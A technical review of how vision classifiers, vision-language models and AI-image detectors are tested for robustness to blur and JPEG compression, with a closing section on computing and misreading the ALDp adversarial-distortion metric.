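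Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how far the embedding moves. They process one image at several settings, such as different JPEG qualities, and scale each embedding to length 1. They then compute three values, each between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less robust:

- The cosine value is (1 − c)/2, where c is the lowest cosine similarity between any two of the embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
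- The Euclidean value is half the largest distance between any two embeddings. It always equals the square root of the cosine value, so it adds no information.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

If an image has only two versions and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the cosine value is 0.01, while the Euclidean value and DivergenceRadius are both 0.1. The last two differ when there are more versions. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine value of 0.75, a Euclidean value of 0.87 and a DivergenceRadius of 1. Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that reaches its maximum whenever the embeddings are spread so evenly that they add up to zero, and only DivergenceRadius always does.

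Liu and colleagues test each corruption at five evenly spaced settings and average the results over many images. The value for each image depends on the embeddings that lie farthest apart, not on how far the embeddings move on average. Testing a wider range of JPEG qualities can raise this value but never lower it, so two published values are comparable only if they were measured over the same range.

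Liu and colleagues found that these measures, which need no labels, can predict accuracy. Accuracy on processed images fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose. A linear model fitted to half of a dataset predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors.

The match is less tidy across types of corruption. Liu and colleagues write that both of their classifiers had the highest DivergenceRadius under defocus blur and lost the most accuracy there. On ImageNet, that is true of the classifier they built on Meta's DINO v2, which lost 4.4 points. The classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP lost 8.3 points under defocus blur but 9.4 under glass blur. (They didn't test Gaussian blur.)

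Comparisons between foundation models need more caution because networks may differ in how widely they spread their embeddings, so the same movement could cross a class boundary in one network and not in another. Under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius on ImageNet was 0.038 for one DINO v2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same size and architecture, but this does not by itself show that the DINO v2 model is more robust. A network that produced the same embedding for every image would have a perfect score of 0, even though its embeddings could not be used to tell images apart.

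### Certified accuracy under blur

The tests so far check only a few strengths of blur or compression. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's label for a particular image stays the same over a range of blurs. *TSS* (2021), by Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues, describes a way to obtain one.

Their guarantee applies to a smoothed version of a classifier, which blurs the input many times at random strengths, runs the original classifier on each result and returns the most common label. It draws the variance of each blur, σ², from an exponential distribution with mean m, so mild blurs are more common than strong ones.

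The proof uses the fact that variances add when one blur follows another. If someone has already blurred the image with variance a, the smoothed classifier sees the original picture at variances of a plus a random amount. Compared with before, the blurs weaker than a have gone, and every stronger one is exp(a/m) times as likely. Let p be the share of random blurs for which the original classifier gave the winning label. In the worst case, every blur that gave another label is still there, so the total share of other labels grows from 1 − p to exp(a/m) × (1 − p). The winning label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which means:

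a < m × ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

Suppose m = 10 and the original classifier labels the picture "dog" for 95% of the random blurs. The limit is 10 × ln(10), or about 23, and its square root is 4.8, so no Gaussian blur with σ below 4.8 can change the smoothed classifier's label for this picture. In practice, the tester uses a cautious lower bound on p, estimated from a sample of random blurs, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence such as 99.9%.

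Certified accuracy at σ = 4 is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least σ = 4. It is a lower limit, because the classifier may also be right where the proof doesn't apply. The guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier used alone, motion blur, JPEG or adversarial perturbations. It also assumes that blurs combine exactly, which is only approximately true in software that cuts off the kernel and rounds to whole brightness levels.

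A certificate adds less for blur than for adversarial attacks. Blur strength is a single number, σ, so a tester can try fifty values and learn almost as much as a certificate would show, with only the gaps between those values unchecked. An attacker can change every pixel value separately, which creates too many combinations to test.

### Resizing and file format

Two testers can use the same model and blur setting and still get different scores if they prepare the images differently. One common difference is whether they resize the images before or after corrupting them. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work? (2021)* resized all images first because its datasets had images of different sizes and shrinking by a fixed factor does less harm to a large image.

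RobustBench, a leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, preprocessed ImageNet-C images incorrectly until May 2022. Its code enlarged each image to 256 pixels and cut out the central 224, although the images were already 224 pixels wide. This discarded nearly a quarter of each image and stretched any blur by about 14%. Removing the extra step swapped the top two models. A later version of ImageNet-C in the dataset library of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also corrected the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding, so scores from the earlier version may not match later ones.

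File format can matter more. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its blurred and noisy test images are also compressed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise (2019)* compared these files with corruptions applied in memory, without saving the result. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but under the strongest Gaussian noise, an Inception v3 network trained on noisy images labelled 57% of pictures correctly when the noise was applied in memory and only 10% when it used the released files.

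An Inception v3 network with ordinary training also did worse on the files under blur. Its accuracy under defocus blur, averaged over the five levels, was 40.3% on images blurred in memory and 31.1% on the files. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* attributes the gaps to compression. This explanation is convincing for noise, which JPEG alters a great deal, but less obvious for blur, which leaves little fine detail for light compression to remove. Some other difference in how the two sets were prepared may have contributed.

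Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend the released files, because everyone then tests on the same images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification (2020)* reports both, treating Gaussian blur applied in memory and Gaussian blur loaded from files as separate corruptions, and likewise for JPEG. Applying blur in memory is probably better for measuring the effect of blur alone, but comparing results with published mCE figures requires the files.

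### What the model has already seen

Training a model on one corruption improves its accuracy on that corruption but may not improve it on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not perform well on other types. If a model was trained on Gaussian blur, high accuracy on Gaussian blur is therefore weak evidence that it can classify out-of-focus photographs.

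Leaving the corruption used in training out of the average is only a partial remedy, because accuracy can also rise on similar corruptions. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, training Inception v3 with Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on corruptions applied in memory by 7.6 points, from 45.0% to 52.6%. That average excludes Gaussian noise but includes shot noise and impulse noise, on which accuracy rose by more than 28 points each. Without those two, the average rose by 3.0 points, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

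It may be impossible to know what images a foundation model was trained on. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and a collection that large almost certainly contains many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Models may also have been overfitted to ImageNet-C over years of development. Croce and colleagues give this as one reason for adding a second set of corruptions to their leaderboard. The second set uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene, so that blur can depend on how far away an object is, and it includes video compression.

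Some methods adjust the model during the test. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. The Bethge Lab replaced these averages with ones computed from the corrupted test images, and ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 with no further training. This may be reasonable for a camera whose lens stays dirty all day, since the system can collect many similar images. But scoring a fixed model on one picture at a time is a different test, so the two results should be listed in separate columns.

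Baseline scores can vary even for the same architecture. Hendrycks and Dietterich list a standard ResNet-50 at 76.7, but warn that another group's ResNet-50 scored 80.6 before any improvement. That group's method reached 74.3, a gain of 6.3 points over its own baseline that appears to be only 2.4 points when measured against the standard one.

### Severity levels and averages

The five severity levels are a convention and weren't derived from how often cameras blur images or websites compress them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting corruptions by how often they occur in the real world, but mCE weights all 15 types equally and adds up the five levels as if each were equally common. A company whose images are all at least JPEG quality 60 learns almost nothing from ImageNet-C's JPEG levels, which run from quality 25 down to 7.

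Researchers also disagree about which levels are fair to include. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Dropping the hardest level lowers any model's average error. In the invented example above, model A's falls from 55% over five levels to 49% over the first four.

An average over severity levels can hide a large loss of accuracy at level 5. AgroVisNet is a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd in phone photographs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports 99.57% accuracy on clean images, averaged over five training runs. The network loses an average of 7.72 percentage points under JPEG compression and 9.18 under blur, but at severity 5 its accuracy is 67.81% under JPEG and 64.06% under blur.

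Assuming that the averages weight all five levels equally, accuracy over the first four levels averages only about 1.7 points below clean accuracy under JPEG and 2.6 points below it under blur. Almost all of the loss comes at the fifth level, where the network gets one picture in three wrong, compared with about one in 230 clean pictures. The average accuracy under JPEG, 91.85%, is too low for the first four levels and far too high for the fifth. With the five separate figures, a farmer's adviser could see that moderate compression does little harm and that the app should reject very poor pictures.

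## What blur and compression tests reveal about classifiers

Large pretrained networks typically lose a few percentage points of accuracy under moderate JPEG compression and more under blur. The loss depends on the model, the kind of blur, and the strength of the blur or compression. Its causes are less certain. Researchers first attributed it to a reliance on texture, or on fine detail in general, but these explanations only partly fit newer models.

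### Losses on photographs of objects and food

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of two classifiers and how much their embeddings moved. The first, a zero-shot classifier, used CLIP to match each picture with the written names of the classes, without training on labelled ImageNet pictures. The second was a linear probe, which adds a single trained layer to a fixed foundation model, here DINO v2. Both foundation models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information across them.

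The table gives clean accuracy and the percentage points lost to each corruption, averaged over its five settings. Food101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| | Zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet | DINO v2 probe, ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP, Food101 | DINO v2 probe, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Loss under JPEG | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Loss under defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
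| Loss under glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Defocus blur, which averages pixels over a disc, is the closest match here to Gaussian blur. Glass blur also swaps neighbouring pixels. Both reduced accuracy more than JPEG compression did, but the blurs and the compression were not applied at equivalent strengths. The JPEG settings ran from quality 70 down to 30, so even the harshest was milder than the first severity level of ImageNet-C. Quality 7 would probably have reduced accuracy far more.

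The probe lost fewer points than CLIP in every row, but it also made fewer mistakes to begin with. On ImageNet, JPEG compression raised CLIP's error rate from 31.6% to 34.9% and the probe's from 13.4% to 15.4%, relative increases of about 10% and 15%. Under defocus blur, the relative increases were 26% and 33%. The probe does better on the number of extra mistakes to expect in a thousand pictures, which the change in points measures, but the two models are much closer in their sensitivity to blur and compression.

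The comparison also can't show which training method is better, because the two classifiers differ in several ways at once. The probe's network, DINO v2, has 1,136 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and CLIP has 304 million. DINO v2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP learned from 400 million captioned ones. The probe's final layer also learned from labelled ImageNet examples, which the zero-shot CLIP classifier did not.

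DivergenceRadius, a measure of how widely an image's embeddings spread, predicted which corruptions would do the most harm. Across the study's nine corruptions, its correlation with the average loss on ImageNet was 0.92 for the zero-shot classifier and 0.89 for the probe.

Predicting errors on a single image is harder. The value measures how far an embedding moves but not whether the model labelled the clean image correctly, and CLIP mislabels almost a third of clean ImageNet images. A mislabelled image can have an embedding that barely moves and still get the wrong label at every JPEG quality. Liu and colleagues report small squared errors for their image-by-image predictions, but predicting the probe's average under JPEG, 84.6%, for every image would also do fairly well, with a mean squared error of about 0.13 at most.

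### Architecture and training data in CLIP models

Researchers can start to separate these influences by comparing many versions of one kind of model. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models with different image networks and training datasets. Its corruption test used only the models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The test included six corruptions that account for scene depth: fog, camera flash, two kinds of focus error and two kinds of motion blur. It did not include JPEG compression or plain Gaussian blur.

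For each corruption, Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy. They fitted one line to the vision transformers and another to the convolutional networks, an older type that slides small filters across the image. The convolutional line was steeper, and the gap in slope grew with severity, especially for fog and for motion blur along the camera's line of sight. They concluded that convolutional CLIP models are more robust. A steeper line means that each extra point of clean accuracy brings a larger gain on corrupted images, but the heights of the lines also affect which type is more accurate on those images at a given clean accuracy.

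Liu and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, CLIP's vision transformers had lower DivergenceRadius values than its convolutional networks of roughly similar size under all nine corruptions. Both results may be right, because they come from different measurements on different models, but neither supports a general rule about architecture. Liu and colleagues measured the movement of embeddings in OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose convolutional versions are ResNets. Tu and colleagues measured accuracy in models that other groups trained on LAION, some of which use ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design.

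The evidence on training data is cleaner because Tu and colleagues could hold the architecture fixed. The table shows average accuracy under the six corruptions at the highest severity, alongside average accuracy on seven image sets without these corruptions (ImageNet and six harder variants of it).

| Network | Training collection | Uncorrupted sets | Six corruptions, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
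| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64% | 34% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 70% | 40% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 38% |

Replacing LAION-2B with a filtered collection of similar size raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6 points, as did moving to a network with more than three times as many parameters on the same data. In both cases, accuracy on the uncorrupted sets rose by about as much. Better data and larger networks therefore improved these models in general, with little sign of a special resistance to blur.

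### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three severity levels, and left the questions unchanged. Their main results are averages over nine of the models on two multiple-choice tests: MMBench, where most questions require looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, where more of the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

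On MMBench, where the models' accuracy on clean images was between 85% and 91%, the lowest level of glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. A severe reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered it by 1.6 points. Saxena and colleagues found that the models lost less accuracy under strong JPEG compression than under mild glass blur. Enlarging and resampling the image or warping it elastically caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

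On MMMU-Pro, the same mild glass blur lowered scores by 5.5 points. This is a smaller drop than on MMBench, but the models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the picture. When Saxena and colleagues compared scores with and without pictures, they found that the pictures added 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur therefore removed about 17% of that gain on MMBench and nearly half of it on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues call this ratio "relative corruption error", a name that Hendrycks and Dietterich had already given to a different quantity.

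Some of the smaller effects are probably chance. Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 1 point on MMBench and 2 points on MMMU-Pro. They report that corruption improved Qwen3-VL-4B's performance on MMMU-Pro, but the average improvement is about half a point, or fewer than three questions.

On both tests, glass blur did the most harm at its lowest level and the least at its highest. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how severe a blur looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Alternatively, the settings may have been out of order. Glass blur has several parameters, including how far pixels move and how many times they swap, so a setting meant to be mild may scramble fine detail more than one meant to be strong.

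They attribute the pattern to the way vision transformers process images in patches. Swapping or stretching pixels changes the structure inside each patch, whereas darkening or compressing the image mostly preserves it. This is plausible but untested, since the study had no matched group of models with a different kind of image network. Model size was not decisive, as the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of the altered settings, compared with 9.8% for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL model. The two families differ in training data and design, so the test can't isolate the cause of the gap.

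Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, stored at 4-bit precision to save memory, with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2, stored at 16-bit precision. Of 100 items that both models had answered correctly, each model got 3 wrong under Gaussian blur. This result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the models are equally robust.

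Erol's blur was also milder than its nominal setting of σ = 2. The 5×5 kernel cuts off so much of the bell curve that the actual standard deviation is about 1.3 pixels. A typical photograph in the source collections is 640 pixels wide, so at full size the blur is 0.2% of the width. Erol likens the setting to level 2 of ImageNet-C, where the blur is about 0.9% of the width.

Because the two models differ in size, precision and architecture, Erol ran two further comparisons. The 4-bit version of the Qwen model lost 3 points more than the 16-bit version, a difference of three images. SmolVLM2 lost three quarters as much as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a difference of one image.

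### Texture and shape

The best-known explanation for classifiers' losses under blur is that they rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 did so 22% of the time. Blur erases fine texture long before it erases an outline, so a network that depends on texture should lose more accuracy than a person does.

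To test the idea, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on several types of blur and on JPEG compression. The results for Gaussian blur supported the idea less well, because a network trained only on repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time but was no better than the standard network on blurred pictures. They suggested this was because the repainted pictures contain many sharp edges, which blur also removes.

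In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape preference from that of style variety. They trained networks on various combinations of edge maps, natural images and repainted images, and found no clear correlation between a network's preference for shape and its robustness to corruption. They concluded that the variety of styles in the training images produced the robustness, and that the preference for shape was a by-product.

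Later models rely less on texture, though fine-tuning can undo some of the change. Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models classified images by shape more often than the other groups of models they tested, whether the image network was a transformer or convolutional. Model size did not explain the difference. Of two models trained on the same 80 million LAION images, the larger used shape 54% of the time and the smaller 63%.

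Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet in the usual way lowered the share of shape choices from 57.5% to 40.1% for the ViT-B/32 network and from 47.3% to 34.5% for ViT-B/16. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same pictures but kept CLIP's original task of matching images with text, the shares fell only to 56.1% and 44.8%. The training task therefore seems to matter more than the pictures. Resolution also matters. Sharper images contain more texture to learn from, and a larger CLIP network chose shape 41% of the time after fine-tuning on 336-pixel images, compared with 47% at 224 pixels.

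These figures describe choices between conflicting cues in artificial pictures, not accuracy under blur. Given Mummadi and colleagues' result, inferring one from the other would be a mistake.

### Coarse and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied frequency, which is easier to measure than texture, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added a faint wave pattern of a single frequency to every test image and recorded the error rate, then repeated this for each frequency, keeping the pattern's L2 size the same. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tolerated only the lowest-frequency patterns. Networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, or on adversarial examples, tolerated high-frequency patterns much better but did worse on some low-frequency ones.

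The same trade-off appeared with corruptions. Both kinds of training improved accuracy on noise and many of the blurs, which mainly alter fine detail, but lowered it on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter broad areas of light and dark.

Learning to ignore fine detail helps a network with both noise and blur, because the network then relies less on the detail that noise adds and blur removes. Training on blurred pictures does not necessarily help as much with noise, since those pictures contain little fine detail for the network to learn to ignore.

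A classifier that ignores fine detail loses useful information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the finest patterns. The networks classified more than half of the pictures correctly, although a person can see almost nothing in them.

Yin and colleagues proposed training on more varied images to avoid the trade-off, and found that AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, improved accuracy across more kinds of corruption. Foundation models have since been trained on far more varied images. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the DINO v2 probe lost 0.5 points under fog, 0.2 under changed contrast and 0.9 under Gaussian noise, and CLIP lost 2.4, 1.1 and 2.4. Neither shows the earlier pattern of robustness to noise at the expense of fog. Defocus blur remained one of the most damaging corruptions for both.

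Frequency also fails to explain much of the vision-language results. The models that Saxena and colleagues tested often tolerated severe noise, which is full of fine detail, but failed when the image was warped. Their performance seems to depend on where the details are as well as how much detail there is.

### Does training on one corruption help with others?

Blurring a small share of the training images is enough to prepare a network for the same blur. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the training images blurred, repeating each experiment ten times. Most of the improvement on blurred test images came from blurring the first 5%, or 2,250 of 45,000 images. Blurring more helped little and tended to raise the loss on clean images, most of all at σ = 2. Each network was tested on the same corruption it was trained on, so the results are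 not evidence that the improvement transfers to other corruptions.

In direct tests, training on one distortion has often transferred poorly to others. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on one distortion at a time and tested them on others. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on most of the rest. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for uniform noise, though the two look alike to a person. But in the Inception v3 experiment described earlier, training on Gaussian noise helped greatly with two similar types of noise, and a little with other corruptions.

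Liu and colleagues tried to make CLIP more resistant to JPEG compression without using labels. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures to give compressed and uncompressed versions of a picture similar embeddings, and added a second goal of keeping the embeddings of clean pictures close to their original positions. With equal weight on both goals, embeddings moved less under compression, and zero-shot accuracy on clean pictures fell from 68.4% to 68.0%. Without the second goal, DivergenceRadius fell to an almost perfect 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to guessing among a thousand classes. They trained only for JPEG, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to blur.

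The relation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks also varies. Adversarial training helped with many blurs in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that it can be a strong general method against corruptions if the training perturbations are the right size. Earlier studies disagreed, partly because they used perturbations chosen for resisting attacks, which can be too large for the best results on corruptions.

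There is less reason to expect robustness to blur to protect a classifier against adversarial attacks than the reverse, because an attacker can search for altered images that a blur test leaves out. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded from their experiments that the two are independent, which is too strong a claim given later work on adversarial training.

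### Comparison with human viewers

Comparing classifiers fairly with people requires a task that both can do. In their study of generalisation, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, as the possible answers, and grouped ImageNet's thousand classes to match. In a laboratory, each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to interrupt further processing, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The researchers collected about 83,000 answers across twelve kinds of distortion, including Gaussian blur at increasing strengths.

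People were more accurate than the three networks in the study (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) on nearly all of the distortions. As the pictures got worse, the networks' mistakes also became less like people's. In a 2017 comparison using blur and noise, Dodge and Karam had similarly found that networks matched or beat people on clear pictures but fell well behind on distorted ones.

Those networks are now old. In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models and 90 people in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The best models, most of them trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, were more accurate than people on most of the 17 test sets. It is therefore no longer generally true that people recognize blurred pictures better than machines do. The models still made mistakes on different pictures than people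 did.

The brief display is meant to limit people to a first impression, which is closer to the single pass that most networks make through an image. People would probably do better with more time, as they have in everyday vision. None of these three studies tested JPEG compression, so they can't show whether people and networks differ in how well they handle it.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

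Blur and compression are a harder test for detectors of AI-generated images than for object classifiers, because much of the evidence that a picture came from a generator rather than a camera is in fine detail. Blurring a picture of a dog may erase the traces that a generator left, even if the dog is still recognizable.

Two of the three recent methods here report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

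Zisman and Shaham (2026), in *RealStats*, build their detector without generated images. It adds slight noise to a picture, measures how far the embeddings from several foundation models move, and checks whether the movements are unusual compared with those for a reference set of real photographs. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, add only fine-grained noise and measure the change halfway through a CLIP network. Durbha, Sureddi and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Classifiers*, train a small classifier on features from models designed to rate image quality, and compare several such models, including CONTRIQUE and ReIQA.

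| Detector | Unprocessed images | Under JPEG | Under Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zisman and Shaham | AUC 0.776 on about 160,000 images | 0.735 at quality 75 | 0.794 with a 3×3 kernel |
| Sonoda and Srinivasan | AUC 0.881 on OpenFake | Moderate loss at strong settings | Fairly stable |
| Durbha and colleagues, CONTRIQUE | 90.0% accuracy on GenImage | More fragile than ReIQA | More fragile than ReIQA |
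| Durbha and colleagues, ReIQA | 81.4% accuracy on GenImage | Behind an existing CLIP-based detector | Best of those compared |

The rows can't be ranked because the datasets, generators and strengths differ. Within each study, though, JPEG compression hurt detectors that coped with blur. The AUC of Zisman and Shaham's detector even rose slightly after blurring. Light blur may remove camera noise that varies from one real photograph to the next, which would make generated pictures stand out more, but their experiment doesn't test this. It also used only one mild blur, so it doesn't show what happens at σ = 3. On OpenFake, the method that came second to Sonoda and Srinivasan's on unprocessed pictures performed close to chance under the strongest JPEG compression.

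Durbha and colleagues also found that the most accurate detector on unprocessed images was more vulnerable to blur and compression. CONTRIQUE beat ReIQA by almost 9 points on clean GenImage pictures but was more vulnerable to both blur (σ from 1 to 5) and JPEG compression (quality from 90 to 30), even though both detectors' training pictures included random blur and compression. Image-quality models are designed to detect such damage, so it isn't surprising that damage changes their features.

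Noise sometimes disturbs real photographs more than generated ones and sometimes less. RIGID, an earlier detector, relies on real photographs having steadier embeddings under noise, while Sonoda and Srinivasan assume that fine-grained noise disturbs real photographs more. Zisman and Shaham found that the order can reverse from one generator or noise strength to another, so their method flags unusual movement in either direction. In Sonoda and Srinivasan's tests, RIGID had an average AUC of 0.760 on GenImage but 0.418 on another collection, Semi-Truth, where reversing its scores would have improved the result.

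Differences in file format can also make compression tests misleading. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) points out that the real pictures in GenImage are JPEG files and the generated ones are not. A detector trained on them can score well by recognising compression, without learning anything about generators. Compressing the test pictures would then make it mistake generated ones for real ones. Removing the differences in compression and image size improved two detectors' accuracy on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. A large drop in accuracy under JPEG compression may therefore reflect a fault in the training set as well as the loss of fine detail.

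Sonoda and Srinivasan also tried their method with other foundation models. Replacing CLIP with a DINO v2 network of the same size lowered the AUC on OpenFake from 0.881 to 0.680. A DINO v3 network scored 0.502, though its small size may partly explain the result. They suggest that DINO's training makes it ignore small local changes. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that JPEG moves the embeddings of DINO v2 less than half as far as those of a CLIP model of the same size. Ignoring fine detail helps a model recognise objects in a compressed photograph, but it can leave a detector with little useful information.

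## Average Lp distortion and how it is computed

Average Lp distortion (ALDp) measures how far, on average, an attack moved the images it succeeded on, relative to the Lp norms of the original images. Researchers use it to measure both how subtle an attack is, where a lower value is better for the attacker, and how much change a classifier tolerates, where a higher value is better for the defender. The formula is the same in both cases, but the second use only makes sense with certain attacks.

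### The formula

ALDp = (1/n) · Σ ‖x_adv − x‖p / ‖x‖p

Here x is an original image, x_adv is the adversarial example made from it, and n is the number of examples that succeeded. The double bars stand for the Lp norm. ALDp is the average of the ratio over all successful examples.

The four-pixel image from earlier has brightnesses (0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40), and the perturbation is (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). All four brightnesses are non-zero, so the image's L0 norm is 4. Its L2 norm is the square root of 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.16, which is 1.044, and its L-infinity norm is 0.80. The perturbation's L0, L2 and L-infinity norms are 2, 0.05 and 0.04. The first row of the table gives the ratios, and the other rows apply the same perturbation to two altered versions of the image.

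| Image | L0 ratio | L2 ratio | L-infinity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Same image at half the brightness | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| Original with 0.5 subtracted from every value | 0.67 | 0.115 | 0.133 |

Halving an image's brightness doubles the L2 and L-infinity ratios even if the perturbation stays the same. The perturbation may not be twice as visible in the darker image, because standard image files already space brightness levels in steps that look roughly equal to the eye.

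The last row matters because many networks take inputs shifted so that average brightness is 0. Computing the norms after that shift changes the ratios, and mid-grey pixels then add almost nothing to the image's norm. Multiplying every value by 255 doesn't change the ratios, since the factor cancels in the division.

### What the division changes

Dividing by the image's norm can reverse a comparison between datasets. FGSM at ε = 0.1 moves an MNIST digit by an L2 distance of up to 2.8 and a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 5.5. A typical digit is mostly black and has an L2 norm of about 9, while a typical photograph has a norm of about 30. The digit's perturbation is therefore smaller by plain distance but larger by ALDp, at about 0.3 compared with 0.18 for the photograph.

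Black backgrounds also skew the L0 ratio. If a digit has 150 non-black pixels and an attack changes 300 pixels, the ratio is 200%, so it can't be read as the share of pixels changed.

Dark images also count for more in the average, because their norms are smaller. If two perturbations both have an L2 norm of 1 and their images have norms of 10 and 40, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.025, which average 0.0625. Dividing the average perturbation norm by the average image norm would give 0.04.

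### Counting only the successes

ALDp leaves out every image on which the attack failed. This can make a weak attack look subtle, because a weak attack tends to succeed only on images that already lay close to a class boundary. In this invented case, two attacks run on the same 1,000 images:

| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average L2 ratio on the 200 easiest images | 0.020 | 0.015 |
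| Average L2 ratio on the other 800 | No successes | 0.050 |
| ALDp with p = 2 | 0.020 | 0.043 |

The strong attack makes smaller changes on average to the 200 images that both attacks succeed on, and it also succeeds on the other 800. Its ALDp is still more than twice as high as the other attack's, because its average includes those 800 harder images. Comparing the attacks on only the 200 shared successes would rank them correctly. Reporting the success rate next to each ALDp would at least alert readers to the problem.

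The average distortion also depends on what counts as a successful attack. For an untargeted attack, Huawei's MindArmour toolkit counts any image whose final label is wrong. This includes images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack, unless the tester removes them first, as DEEPSEC did. Such images can make up most of the successes when an attack is weak or a classifier is well defended. Guo and colleagues report a defended CIFAR-10 network that mislabelled 20.1% of clean images and 24.2% of images after an L1 attack, so about five in six of the errors after the attack could have been there before it.

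For a targeted attack, MindArmour averages distortion only over images that received the chosen label. It excludes images that received a different wrong label, although an untargeted test would include them.

### Published figures and published code

DEEPSEC lists an L2 value of 5.423 for FGSM at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. This appears to be the perturbation's plain length, not divided by the image's norm, because it is about 2% below the maximum possible length of 5.54 (0.1 × √3,072). The length falls slightly below that maximum if some pixel values are clipped at 0 or 1. As a ratio, 5.4 would mean that the perturbations were more than five times as long as the images, while the formula should give something near 0.2.

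This inference is based only on arithmetic. Anyone reusing the numbers should check the calculation in the metric scripts, which Ling and colleagues keep in the "Evaluations" folder of their public repository.

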